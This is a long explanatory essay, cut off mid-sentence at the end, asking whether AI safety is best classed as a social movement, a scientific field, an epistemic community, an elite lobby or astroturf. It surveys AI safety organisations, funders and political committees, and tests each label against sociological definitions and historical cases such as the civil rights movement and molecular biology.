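# Is AI safety a social movement, a scientific field or an elite lobby?

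## Who and what is being classified

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The term also refers to the people and organisations who contribute to that effort through research, policy work, funding or campaigning. Some observers see them as a social movement, some as a scientific field or community of experts, and some as a lobby that billionaires and AI companies pay for. These observers disagree partly about facts, but a good deal of the disagreement arises because they use the same name for different groups of people.

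### The parts of AI safety

Technical research came first. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to hasten human-level AI. Its staff changed course in 2005 after concluding that such a system might wipe people out. Campos and Schiff trace the field's core mission to that conclusion in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Researchers now try to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend (alignment), to work out what happens inside a model (interpretability) and to measure what a model can do. Some work in companies, such as Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the first large university centre, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Others work in non-profits such as the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano set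 up after leading the safety team at OpenAI. The center later produced an auditing organisation, now called METR, that evaluates the companies' models.

Policy institutes work on law and regulation. According to its entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Legal Priorities Project opened in 2020 to conduct and support legal research, two years after the idea came up in a student group at Harvard Law School.

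Many of these bodies depend on funders. The main funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It pays for research groups, conferences and the training of newcomers. Much of that training happens in fellowship programmes. MATS, for instance, pairs candidates with experienced mentors who teach them to do safety research, while other fellowships place people in government offices or think tanks.

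Other groups address the public. PauseAI organises street protests calling for a halt to the most advanced AI development. ControlAI, a campaign group in London, pays popular video makers to discuss AI safety with their audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted 1.6 million views for a single paid collaboration, compared with just over 8,000 for everything on the group's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026.

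AI safety groups have recently come to include election committees. Public First Action, a US non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, gives money to three super PACs, which are committees that may spend without limit on elections. One is non-partisan, one backs Democrats and one backs Republicans (Transformer, *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*).

### Effective altruism, existential risk and AI ethics

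Many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, a philosophy and community focused on doing the most good with a given amount of money or time. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Effective altruists ask what would have happened without a given grant, so they see little value in funding research that other teams would have done anyway. They began with global poverty, and many have since turned to dangers that could cut off humanity's future.

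Such a danger is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. He gave AI that does not share human goals one in ten, and nuclear war and climate change one in a thousand each. That ranking helps explain why people who worry about humanity's long-term future spend so much of their time on AI. But Bliss (2024) notes in *Existential Advocacy* that researchers who offer such estimates admit they could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and that William MacAskill, another philosopher in the same circle, puts the total risk below one per cent.

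AI ethics is a neighbouring community whose members focus on harm that AI systems already do, such as biased hiring tools, mass surveillance, exploited workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models, is one of its best-known members. The two communities clashed in public in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. Critics replied that the letter focused on speculative risks and left out present harms. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, who describe that exchange, call the communities overlapping, and people in both do worry about privacy, manipulation and lost jobs.

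The word "safety" does not separate them. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition, which counts any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. That definition includes Gebru's work, but they find that it fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk. Policymakers also use the word in different ways. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination and bias as safety issues, with SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill aimed at preventing mass casualties and huge financial damage. A model could pass either standard and fail the other. Wang concludes that "AI safety" is a boundary object, a term loose enough for different communities to cooperate around without agreeing on what it means.

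### Who uses which label

Academics and journalists both call AI safety a movement. Bliss, a legal scholar, writes of a "movement to mitigate existential risk" and compares its lawyers with those who served earlier social movements. Journalists use the word freely, even when it doesn't quite fit the facts they report. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes years of an "inside game", in which advocates took jobs at AI labs, in government and at think tanks. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, was more careful. His *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024) compared the community to a lump of play-doh that takes the shape of whoever held it last, and left open whether it was a movement able to mobilise popular support or only a group of people with similar worries.

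Participants often call AI safety a field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 specialists, uses that word and reports that the field is more divided on big questions than an outsider might guess. Social researchers use a more exact term. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe an "epistemic community" whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge and have spread through industry, universities and policy organisations. They think the community's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge have fused, and that outsiders need to understand this fusion before they can judge the claims.

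Most descriptions of AI safety as a lobby come from its political opponents. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a "sprawling network" of election committees, philanthropies, non-profits and advocacy groups. The Dossier, a partisan outlet, calls the campaign group Humans First "astroturf", meaning a campaign that hides its sponsor and poses as spontaneous public support. The US Defense Department joined these critics in September 2026 with a post that set "Americanism" against effective altruism.

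The scholars Campos and Schiff make a calmer form of the charge. They contrast mass public movements with what they call an elite-led project, and they prefer to call the whole thing a "philanthropic sector". They also call it "the movement" throughout their chapter, which suggests how casually people swap these words. Journalists swap them too, as in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which uses "movement" in the headline and "field" in the text.

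Sympathisers reject the harshest version of the lobby charge, that warnings about AI are a corporate plot to advertise products or shut out competitors. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* points to researchers with no company ties who are just as worried, and to Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, who was discussing the danger in 2013, years before he had a company to promote. This is decent evidence about motives, but it doesn't rule out the lobby label, because sincere people can still form an elite lobby if they get their way through rich donors and private access to officials.

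### Where the boundary falls

Choosing a label first requires specifying whether it applies to a person, an organisation or a whole network, which social scientists would recognise as a unit-of-analysis problem. "Social movement" describes PauseAI well enough, but it is a poor fit for an alignment team at Anthropic, whose members mostly run experiments and work for the company whose products they study. A grant-maker does not organise protests or run experiments. Studying only the protesters, or only the donors, therefore reveals little about AI safety as a whole.

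Some organisations also fit more than one category. ControlAI does both public-awareness work and lobbying. Its YouTube views make it look like a public-awareness group, but Ji (2026), in *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London*, calls it a "lobby shop". Ji is hostile to the group and had to correct an earlier headline claiming that it drafted the American bill. According to the corrected version, which relies on reporting by TIME, ControlAI wrote a British bill against superintelligence and consulted on the American one. Individuals can also fit more than one category. Leike runs alignment research and has given money to Public First Action's committees, while Holden Karnofsky founded the grant-maker that became Coefficient Giving and now works at Anthropic.

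Analysts group the people fighting over AI policy in different ways. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a guide the Higher Ground Institute updated on 6 November 2026, sorts those in the United States into six factions: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. Gage takes her spending figures from a campaign-finance tracker that has only two sides, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", and she objects that these names hide the factions. She finds two of them on the "pro-safety" side. People in the AI Safety faction think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules on the leading companies. They work on elections mainly through the Public First network, whose big donor is Anthropic. AI Populists think the problem is who controls AI, and their committees draw on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

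How AI safety is classified depends on which groups are counted, even if none of them behaves differently. The tracker counts trade unions, which makes AI safety look more like a movement. Under Gage's boundary, the unions drop out and what remains on the electoral side relies heavily on one AI company's money, so "elite lobby" begins to sound fair.

Gage's own boundary is somewhat blurred. The September version of her guide, *The AI Factions*, counts Guardrails Alliance among the populists but reports that its largest single donor was an OpenAI employee. It also describes a dispute within the AI Safety faction between MIRI's purists, who want to shut down advanced AI development, and the circle around Coefficient Giving and Anthropic. Some in the faction regard Anthropic as a hypocrite, and others regard it as the best hope. Whether to count Anthropic may be the most consequential boundary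 decision, since leaving it out removes both a large employer of safety researchers and the most obvious evidence for a corporate lobby.

Other analysts use different categories. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) separates "safetyists", who do research and campaign, from effective altruists, who mostly provide the money. The guide's own examples don't fit this distinction, because its list of well-known effective altruists includes Yudkowsky, whose institute does research. *AI discourse analyzed*, a forum post, used an AI model to summarise the views of about 740 accounts from some 400,000 tweets, then grouped the accounts into five clusters. Two of these were safety clusters, the "Pragmatic Safety Establishment" and the "High P(doom)ers". P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. Schneier on Security's earlier *The A.I.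 Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* divides the entire debate into three camps.

The widest definition of the field includes governments. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts half a dozen national bodies among the field's backers and says public money overtook philanthropy around 2023. A state laboratory is hard to describe as a movement or a lobby. The narrowest definition is Leicht's in *The Flood*, which covers only AI safety policy work in Washington and describes a handful of advocacy organisations with a narrow range of tactics. The Stanford Review also draws a wide boundary, but bases it on association. Its evidence that one campaigner belongs to the network includes an account on the Effective Altruism Forum and a 2016 conference talk. A test that loose will always make the network look large and coordinated.

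### What depends on the label

The choice of label determines what evidence an investigator looks for. To study a movement, they count marchers, members and signatures. To study a field, they read its papers and check whether other researchers cite them and can reproduce the results. To study a lobby, they trace donations and meetings with officials. An investigator who starts with the wrong label can search honestly and still find nothing useful, since street turnout, for example, reveals very little about the quality of interpretability research.

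The choice of category also affects how AI safety's growth is explained. Scholars of social movements ask whether a grievance spread or whether money and staff became available. Sociologists of science ask how a group of researchers persuaded or bypassed sceptical colleagues. Scholars of lobbying would naturally look first at the sponsors.

The three categories also raise different questions about legitimacy. An expert who advises a legislator claims a hearing because of what they know, while a movement claims one on behalf of the people it represents. AI safety has trouble making the second claim because many of the people it hopes to protect are not yet born. One of Bliss's interviewees remarked that future generations "don't get to chime in". A lobby has to account for its funding. Public First Action lists transparency as its top AI policy issue, yet Transformer found that it had passed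 money to its super PACs from donors it would not name, which Transformer called ironic. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley and the largest individual donor whose name was public, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". That is true for a political committee, but researchers who ask AI companies to be more transparent would usually hold themselves to a stricter rule.

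## What each label requires

Labels for political groups usually carry praise or blame. Tilly (2004), in *Social Movements, 1768-2004*, notes that calling an event a riot stigmatises everyone who took part, while calling it a landslide or a peace settlement improves its organisers' reputations. "Social movement" has become a flattering term, so people tend to apply it to campaigns they approve of, whether or not it fits. "Lobby" and "astroturf" express disapproval. Social scientists defined all these terms with older cases in mind, and their definitions give some protection against name-calling if an investigator can turn them into evidence to look for.

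### Social movement

In *The concept of social movement*, Diani (1992) defines a movement as a network of informal interactions among many people, groups or organisations who are engaged in a political or cultural conflict and share a collective identity. He based this definition on a comparison of four schools of research, whose definitions had more in common than most scholars assumed. Sociologists had for years applied the word to revolutions, religious sects, political organisations and single-issue campaigns without agreeing on what it covered.

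Evidence of a network would be several independent groups that pass information, expertise or money to one another without a common chain of command. A single organisation, such as Diani's examples of Common Cause (an American citizens' lobby) and the Sierra Club (an environmental group), never qualifies. Either can belong to a movement, but Diani thinks "public interest group" is a better name for an organisation like Common Cause on its own.

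A conflict needs an opponent whose interests would suffer if the claims succeeded. Diani includes cultural conflicts, so a movement can spend years trying to change how people think and rarely march.

Identity is harder to observe. Members must see themselves as on the same side, and outsiders must see them that way too. They can quarrel, and Diani expects factions, but their sense of belonging has to outlast any one campaign. If it doesn't, they are a coalition, whose members cooperate only as long as it suits them. Evidence of identity would include the names people use for themselves and what they keep doing together after a campaign ends.

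Diani deliberately leaves protest out of the definition. He also rejects the idea that movement organisations must be loose or amateurish, since churches, union branches, bureaucratic interest groups and occasionally even political parties have belonged to movements. An organisation with salaried lobbyists can therefore be part of one. This breadth makes the definition fairly easy to satisfy. Diani later reported that the sociologist Alberto Melucci, who reserved the term "movement" for conflicts that the existing system cannot absorb, had dismissed his version as "empiricist". In practice, most policy campaigns that fail the definition fail on the identity condition, because nearly all of them have allies and an opponent.

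Tilly looks instead at what people do in public. He requires a campaign, a sustained and organised effort to make claims on an authority. That authority can be a government or a property owner, so a company can be the target. Campaigners must draw on a familiar set of actions such as rallies, vigils, petitions, public meetings and statements to the press. They must also show worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, which Tilly shortens to WUNC. Sober clothes and the presence of clergy signal worthiness. Matching banners and chants signal unity, signatures and full streets signal numbers, and standing for hours in bad weather signals commitment. Tilly requires all of these together, so a one-off petition doesn't count as a social movement, however many people sign it.

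*How Tilly's WUNC Works* describes WUNC-12, a scale for measuring these displays, and three online experiments on whether bystanders would join a movement. The results broadly supported the idea that impressions of the four qualities help explain willingness to take part. These impressions were also associated with believing that the movement was legitimate and effective. Online experiments are a weak substitute for a real march, but these suggest that bystanders notice roughly what Tilly thought they did. His dates are more disputable. He placed the origin of the social movement after 1750, but Ebbinghaus (2024), in *Decoupling social movements from modernity*, argues that the German Peasants' Revolt of 1524 and 1525 already met his criteria.

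Diani's and Tilly's definitions can classify the same group differently. Tilly warns against confusing a movement with the organisations and networks that support it, whereas for Diani the network is the movement. A dozen research institutes whose staff shared an identity and an opponent but never addressed the public would be a movement under Diani's definition but not under Tilly's. Under either definition, lobbying doesn't determine whether a group is a movement. Commons Library's *What is a social movement?* reproduces Tilly's later definition with Sidney Tarrow, which lists lobbying among a movement's public performances, alongside marches and petitions.

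McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, require much less. They define a movement as a set of opinions and beliefs in a population that represents preferences for changing some part of the social structure or the distribution of rewards. The people who hold these opinions don't need to have marched or even met, so an opinion poll could establish that such a movement exists.

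They then define organisations separately. A formal body that identifies its goals with those preferences is a social movement organisation, and all the bodies pursuing the same broad goals make up a social movement industry. People who believe in the goals are adherents, and people who supply money or time are constituents. Conscience constituents give resources but don't stand to gain directly. McCarthy and Zald call an organisation "professional" if it seeks its resources mainly from conscience constituents, and observe that such organisations tend to use few of their supporters for labour. They also allow that some people who provide money or facilities don't share the movement's values.

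McCarthy and Zald accept that older Americans needed money for medical care, but argue that this need did not directly lead them to organise for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. Legislation was already before Congress, and the American Medical Association had claimed that older people weren't complaining about their care. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, then organised older people into groups to press for the bill.

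A definition this broad covers almost any cause that has some public sympathy and an organisation behind it, and Diani complained that the term "professional social movement" added little to "public interest group". McCarthy and Zald were also uneasy about the distinction. In a footnote, they borrow a rule from the political scientist Theodore Lowi and admit that they lack a better one. Under Lowi's rule, which an investigator can at least check, a movement organisation becomes an interest group when it is highly institutionalised and has routine, stable ties with a government agency.

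### Scientific field

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described science in a 1975 article as a competition for scientific authority, by which he meant both technical ability and social standing. Scientists compete mainly for recognition from their rivals, who are best equipped to find fault with their work. The more they do so, the more independent the field is from the state, the market and the press.

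Newcomers to a scientific field need training before they can compete. Peers decide which results are good, and a researcher who turns out to be wrong loses standing even if funders or journalists still like the conclusion. A field can therefore rely on outside money, as most do, but the case for calling it a field weakens when the funders also decide which findings stand.

A small group is unlikely to resemble physics as a whole, so the fair comparison is with a specialty, a cluster of researchers who work on the same problems and read one another's papers.

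Karin Knorr-Cetina's *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) compares how high-energy physicists and molecular biologists work. An epistemic culture is the set of arrangements through which people in a field come to know what they know. The physicists worked in collaborations of hundreds and spent much of their effort understanding their detectors' errors. The biologists worked in small laboratories, mostly on their own experiments, and when a procedure failed they tended to vary it and try again.

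Both groups were doing science, so her work doesn't support the complaint that a community isn't a field because its methods look odd to people in neighbouring fields. An investigator can ask whether the community's members have recognisable ways of producing evidence and settling disputes. This test is weak on its own, because theologians and wine tasters also have shared methods, and few people would call either group scientists. To count as scientific, a community also needs results that outsiders can check, and critics whose objections its members have to answer.

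### Epistemic community

Experts who advise governments are doing something different from research, and the political scientist Peter Haas gave the standard account of them in 1992. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised competence in some area and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members can come from several disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about what causes what, tests for whether a claim is valid, and a policy project. Haas had earlier studied the marine scientists and officials who helped bring Mediterranean governments into a joint plan to clean up their sea.

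A group has to meet all of these conditions at once. Members of a movement may share values and a policy project but disagree about what counts as proof, while members of an academic discipline may share causal beliefs and standards of proof without wanting any law passed. A group also can't declare itself "recognised". Officials have to seek its advice, and outside experts have to accept that its members know the subject.

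Haas also proposed a way to tell such a community from an interest group. If new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, the experts would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would stay and look for another argument. This test is hard to run because a central belief may take decades to collapse, but smaller reversals are easier to find. If experts publicly drop a claim that was helping their side, that is some evidence for the label. Evidence against it would be experts keeping the same recommendation while repeatedly changing their justification.

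### Elite lobby

Lobbying is an ordinary part of politics. In *The Governmental Process* (1951), David Truman described an interest group as people with a shared attitude who make claims on other groups in society, and he expected rival groups to keep one another in check. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson gave a reason to doubt this. When everyone gets a benefit whether or not they helped to win it, each person is tempted to leave the work to others. A few firms with a lot at stake can overcome this problem more easily than millions of people who each have a little at stake.

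Lobbies and movements differ more clearly in how they influence policy than in why they do it. Tilly observes that groups with money, connections and prestige mostly won their political rights by negotiating directly with governments. An investigator would therefore look at meetings, advisory posts and draft bills, and ask whether the group could get the same results without public supporters.

"Elite" is a further claim from a different tradition. C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that the leaders of the large corporations, the military and the executive branch of the US government formed a connected group. They came from similar backgrounds, moved between one another's institutions and made the most important decisions. G. William Domhoff, who began publishing on the subject in the 1960s, described how such a group might turn its wishes into law. In his account, foundations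 and companies fund think tanks and discussion groups, experts there write proposals, and some of them later take government posts. Domhoff judged who held power by asking who benefits, who governs and who wins.

Robert Dahl, another political scientist, objected in 1958 that critics were treating the potential for control as actual control. To show that an elite rules, he argued, a researcher must show that it regularly prevails in actual decisions where its preferences differ from those of other groups. By that standard, a chart of shared board seats proves little, and the Stanford Review's list of forum accounts and conference talks proves even less. Dahl's critics replied that his test misses cases where a powerful group keeps an issue off the agenda, so that no contested decision ever occurs. Both points are fair. Ties between donors, think tanks and officials are a reason to suspect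 an elite lobby, but testing that suspicion requires a record of who got what they wanted.

In McCarthy and Zald's terms, a billionaire who funds a cause from which he gains nothing is a conscience constituent. He may also be an elite sponsor in Domhoff's sense, and the same donation is evidence for both descriptions.

### Scientific/intellectual movement

The label "scientific/intellectual movement" describes groups that do research and compete for influence at the same time. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, define these movements as collective efforts to pursue research programmes or other intellectual projects "in the face of resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community". Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) quotes this as the shortest version of their definition. Their theory draws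 on the sociology of ideas, social studies of science and research on social movements, and uses cases of both success and failure.

*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview on MIRI's own website, gives the longer definition in six parts. Participants have a more or less coherent programme, which the core members consciously work towards. Their practices are contentious by the standards of the surrounding field. That makes the effort political, since anyone who wants to change a field also wants to change who holds its power, attention and money. Participants act collectively and are organised. The movement lasts for a limited time. Its aims can vary widely, and may include opening a neglected topic, promoting a new theory, introducing a method or redrawing the boundary between disciplines.

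Resistance is the condition most likely to rule a group out as a movement. *R5* (2023), a reader's notes on the paper, points out that scholars whose ideas meet no opposition don't need a movement, because they are doing normal science. The time limit also matters, because a successful movement can become an ordinary field. Concept Cartography's *scientific/intellectual movement (sim)* gives gender studies, disability studies and indigenous studies as examples.

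Frickel and Gross add four propositions about when such movements appear and succeed.

- **High-status complainants.** A movement is more likely to emerge when prominent scholars are unhappy with the main tendencies of their field. Breaking with colleagues is risky, and Frickel and Gross doubt that ambition alone explains why anyone does it. Established scholars can best afford the risk, with well-connected younger ones not far behind. Harold Garfinkel's opposition to Talcott Parsons, then a dominant figure in American sociology, led to ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday life. Newcomers can bring grievances too. Women and Black scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s found that the accepted wisdom didn't match their experience.
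- **Resources.** Success is more likely when participants can get jobs, prestige and organisational support. *R5* singles out money and opportunities to publish as the fundamental resources. Members eventually need secure academic posts, and a department is especially valuable because it reproduces the movement's identity from one cohort to the next. Frickel and Gross also suggest that fields with an individualistic working culture breed new movements more readily, while a collective culture helps a movement to establish itself.
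- **Places to recruit.** Participants need settings in which they have sustained contact with possible recruits. Laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments all serve, particularly those connected to graduate programmes.
- **Framing.** Participants have to present their ideas so that they resonate with the concerns of people already in the field. They appeal to the kind of thinker a recruit wants to be, and they argue about what the movement stands for. They also tell a story of its origins and explain how it differs from its competitors.

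These propositions predict a movement's success but aren't part of the definition. A group with no money, no famous supporters and no summer school can still be a scientific/intellectual movement, though it would probably fail. Evidence that a rich donor paid for a research programme therefore doesn't show that the label fits. An investigator still has to show that the programme was organised and that colleagues objected to it.

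Each of the theory's propositions assumes that other things are equal, and Muehlhauser presents the set as a starting point drawn from case studies. Understanding Society argues that "general theory" is too grand a name, because it offers some generalisations about helpful conditions but little explanation of how particular institutions and networks produced particular changes. Frickel, by contrast, worried in the interview that case studies, though rich in detail about a single movement, reveal little about the broader political and institutional conditions, so he wanted more comparative work.

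Frickel and Gross also set aside whether an idea is true, and treat its acceptance as the result of a social process. Frickel told Muehlhauser that the ideas that win are those whose champions organise support for them, though new ideas are still necessary. In climate science, he argued, good data weren't enough to defeat a well-organised opposition. So the label isn't an insult, since having to organise didn't make climate scientists' evidence any weaker.

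*R5* lists four differences that Frickel and Gross see between scholarly movements and ordinary social movements. Scholarly movements have fewer people, less money and less publicity. Their goals are narrower, and the public may never notice that one has won. The stakes are lower, because a participant usually risks a professional reputation while a protester in some countries risks prison or death, and the tactics differ accordingly. Frickel and Gross describe the tactics of scholarly movements as "mundane actions directed at contentious ends". The leaders of scholarly movements tend to be high-status intellectuals, whereas the leaders of social movements have rarely come from the social elite. *R5* describes this last comparison as strained, with some reason, since a famous professor isn't necessarily upper-class.

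The label describes a group with the organisation and appetite for conflict of a movement and the aims and audience of a science. The resistance that counts comes from other scholars, whom the group also has to persuade. A group that mainly wants to change the law, and argues mainly with legislators and companies, does not fit Frickel and Gross's description, even if all its members hold doctorates. Frickel has since worked on a companion theory, "shadow mobilization", to explain how experts become involved in social movements.

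A hybrid can also turn into a field. *New academic fields as social movements* treats the rise of strategic management, a branch of business studies, as a successful movement. Its founders had to claim problems that existing fields couldn't solve, gather resources, and earn legitimacy from the academic establishment. They earned that legitimacy partly through persuasion and partly by adopting the norms, styles and standards of neighbouring fields. A reader could look for this change by checking whether a group's papers increasingly resemble those of neighbouring fields.

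### Astroturf

An astroturf campaign has a hidden sponsor but poses as spontaneous public support. The name is a play on "grassroots" and refers to artificial grass. Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas used it in 1985 for a flood of letters that served the insurance industry, which he thought he could tell apart from grassroots letters.

In *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), the sociologist Edward Walker studied the consultants whom companies, trade associations and advocacy groups hire to get members of the public to write letters, call legislators or turn up at hearings. Much of the work consists of finding people who are likely to agree with the client and making it easier for them to act. These participants may be sincere, and Walker does not dismiss all of this activity as fake. He worries more generally that those who can pay for this service get a public voice that others don't.

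Accusations of astroturfing combine two complaints that need separate evidence. The first is that the sponsor is hidden. An investigator can test this by finding out who founded the group, who funds it and who writes its material, and whether its supporters and the officials they addressed could have known this at the time. The second is that the support would not exist without payment. The best evidence for this comes from before the money arrived and after it stopped. For example, an investigator can check whether supporters do anything unpaid, and can phone them a month later to see whether they remember the cause and still agree with it.

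A campaign can fail either test without failing the other. If a company secretly pays for the buses that carry people to a protest they badly wanted to attend, it conceals its role, but the protesters' anger is real. A company that openly pays actors to cheer at its launch is buying support without hiding anything. A campaign is astroturf in the full sense only if it conceals its sponsor and gives a false impression of spontaneous support, and the charge is strongest when the support is also bought.

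The second test is harder than it sounds, because organisers always contribute something. McCarthy and Zald even claim that issue entrepreneurs and organisations can define, create and manipulate grievances. According to AcaWiki's *Resource mobilization and social movements*, they also hypothesise that organisations funded by isolated constituents are more likely to recruit beneficiaries "for strategic purposes" than for organisational work. The people the cause would help may therefore appear at hearings without running the organisation. This is an awkward middle case, because they are real supporters but somebody else chose their role. An investigator could learn a lot by asking whether they have any say in decisions.

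Elite lobbying is astroturf only if it passes off a sponsor's campaign as a spontaneous one. A trade association that sends registered lobbyists to meet officials under its own name uses money and access but doesn't pretend to be a popular movement. American law also lets a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may lobby and do some election work, keep its donors' names private. That secrecy may be a good reason to distrust a group, but it doesn't by itself make the group astroturf.

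Funding does not make a protest fake. McCarthy and Zald describe the Massachusetts Welfare Rights Organization, whose members were poor and stood to gain from its success. Protests by such groups attract attention, and then resources, from better-off sympathisers. The money comes after the protest, whereas critics who call a crowd paid assume it came first.

### Three clear cases

The US civil rights movement passes every version of the movement test. McCarthy and Zald name four of its organisations, including the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE). They also cite a study of a 1961 demonstration sponsored by CORE's Baltimore chapter, which found that many participants were involved in other groups too, so the movement had the overlapping network Diani requires.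 Levine, in *what is a social movement?*, says the movement included a political party, the Black Panthers and a railway porters' union, but none of them defined it. The movement also made the public displays Tilly requires. Black residents of Montgomery stayed off the buses for more than a year, and about a quarter of a million people marched on Washington in 1963, many in their Sunday clothes.

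The civil rights movement had help from outsiders, including white liberals from the North. It also had an expert wing, the NAACP lawyers who argued the school segregation cases before the Supreme Court. But the people who stood to benefit were organising, marching and going to jail themselves, so the movement was not an elite lobby, though it could plausibly have looked like one to someone who studied only the lawyers and donors.

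Molecular biology is now a scientific field, but it went through a phase that closely resembles Frickel and Gross's hybrid. Warren Weaver, who directed natural science funding at the Rockefeller Foundation, used the name in 1938 for work the foundation was supporting. Physicists of high standing, including Max Delbrück, came to biology dissatisfied with how it explained heredity. From 1945, Delbrück's circle recruited newcomers through a summer course on bacterial viruses at Cold Spring Harbor, near New York. Molecular biologists also met resistance, including from the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who mocked them for practising biochemistry without a licence.

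Molecular biology became a science even though the foundation funded it and Weaver chose its name. Weaver could pay for experiments but couldn't decide their results. When Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl showed in 1958 how DNA copies itself, their result stood because other biologists could examine the method and repeat it. If the foundation's approval had been enough to protect a finding from criticism, molecular biology would have failed Bourdieu's test.

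The National Smokers Alliance is the standard example of astroturf. Philip Morris and the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller set it up in 1993 and presented it as a group of ordinary smokers defending their rights. Paid recruiters signed up smokers in bars and bowling alleys, and the alliance claimed to have millions of members. A smoker would not have guessed Philip Morris's role from the name, but reporters soon traced the tobacco money.

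The test for bought support gives a slightly less clear answer. Many smokers did resent smoking bans, so the company didn't have to invent the opinion. It paid for the organisation and for the appearance that smokers had built it. In Tilly's terms, the alliance could show numbers on a membership list but very little commitment, since signing a card in a bar takes almost no effort. On McCarthy and Zald's definition, the resentful smokers would still have been a movement, which is a good reason not to use that definition alone.

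### The tests side by side

| Label | What an investigator should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Social movement (Diani) | Independent groups with informal ties, an opponent, and an identity that lasts between campaigns | One organisation acting alone, or allies who share no identity and part after a vote |
| Social movement (Tilly) | A sustained public campaign, with repeated displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment | Private persuasion only, or a single petition or march with nothing after it |
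| Social movement (McCarthy and Zald) | People in the population who want a particular social change, whether or not they have organised | Polls that find hardly anyone who wants the change |
| Scientific field | Trained researchers who judge one another's work, shared methods, and results that outsiders can check | Funders or campaigners who decide which findings stand, or errors that cost nobody any standing |
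| Epistemic community | Recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy project | Outside experts who reject their competence, or advice that stays fixed after its evidence collapses |
| Elite lobby | A few large funders, private access to officials, and wins over organised opposition | Success that depends on mass participation, or repeated defeats on the issues its funders care about |
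| Scientific/intellectual movement | An organised research programme that other scholars resist | Colleagues who raise no objection, or a group that seeks to change laws and has no research programme |
| Astroturf | A concealed sponsor behind a show of spontaneous support, most clearly when the support is bought | A sponsor whom participants and officials could easily identify, or supporters who were active before the money came and stayed after it stopped |

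## Interviews and close studies of the community

Most of what outsiders know about how the AI safety community works comes from a few qualitative studies. The researchers interviewed participants, worked alongside them, read their forums or traced their funding, mostly between 2022 and 2024. Although they saw many of the same organisations and careers, some described an epistemic community, others a movement and others a philanthropic sector.

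### Four ways into the community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began their study in spring 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into effective altruist causes. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had noticed a tight-knit group at AI events as a graduate student and wanted to see how the new money would affect its influence. In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*, Ahmed (2023) explains that the team read the founding texts on existential risk, identified which research, fellowships and organisations were getting money, and then analysed what that money produced.

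Ahmed describes this work as closer to a map of institutions, although *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for researchers, calls it an ethnography. Following the grants shows what funders wanted to exist, but reveals less about researchers' daily work. According to Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, the team later started a separate project on the working practices of alignment researchers.

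In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the team examined four sites where people join the community and produce its knowledge.

**Web forums and career advice.** A student who has read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* might look for others who take it seriously and find them on the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, points such people towards jobs such as alignment research at OpenAI. Newcomers also learn from the forums what a good argument looks like. On LessWrong, according to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, moderators check every member's first contribution, readers vote posts up or down, and some members' votes count for more than others'. Established members therefore judge newcomers, as they do in academic journals, but they gain voting power by writing things that earlier voters liked rather than being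 chosen by an editor for their knowledge of the subject.

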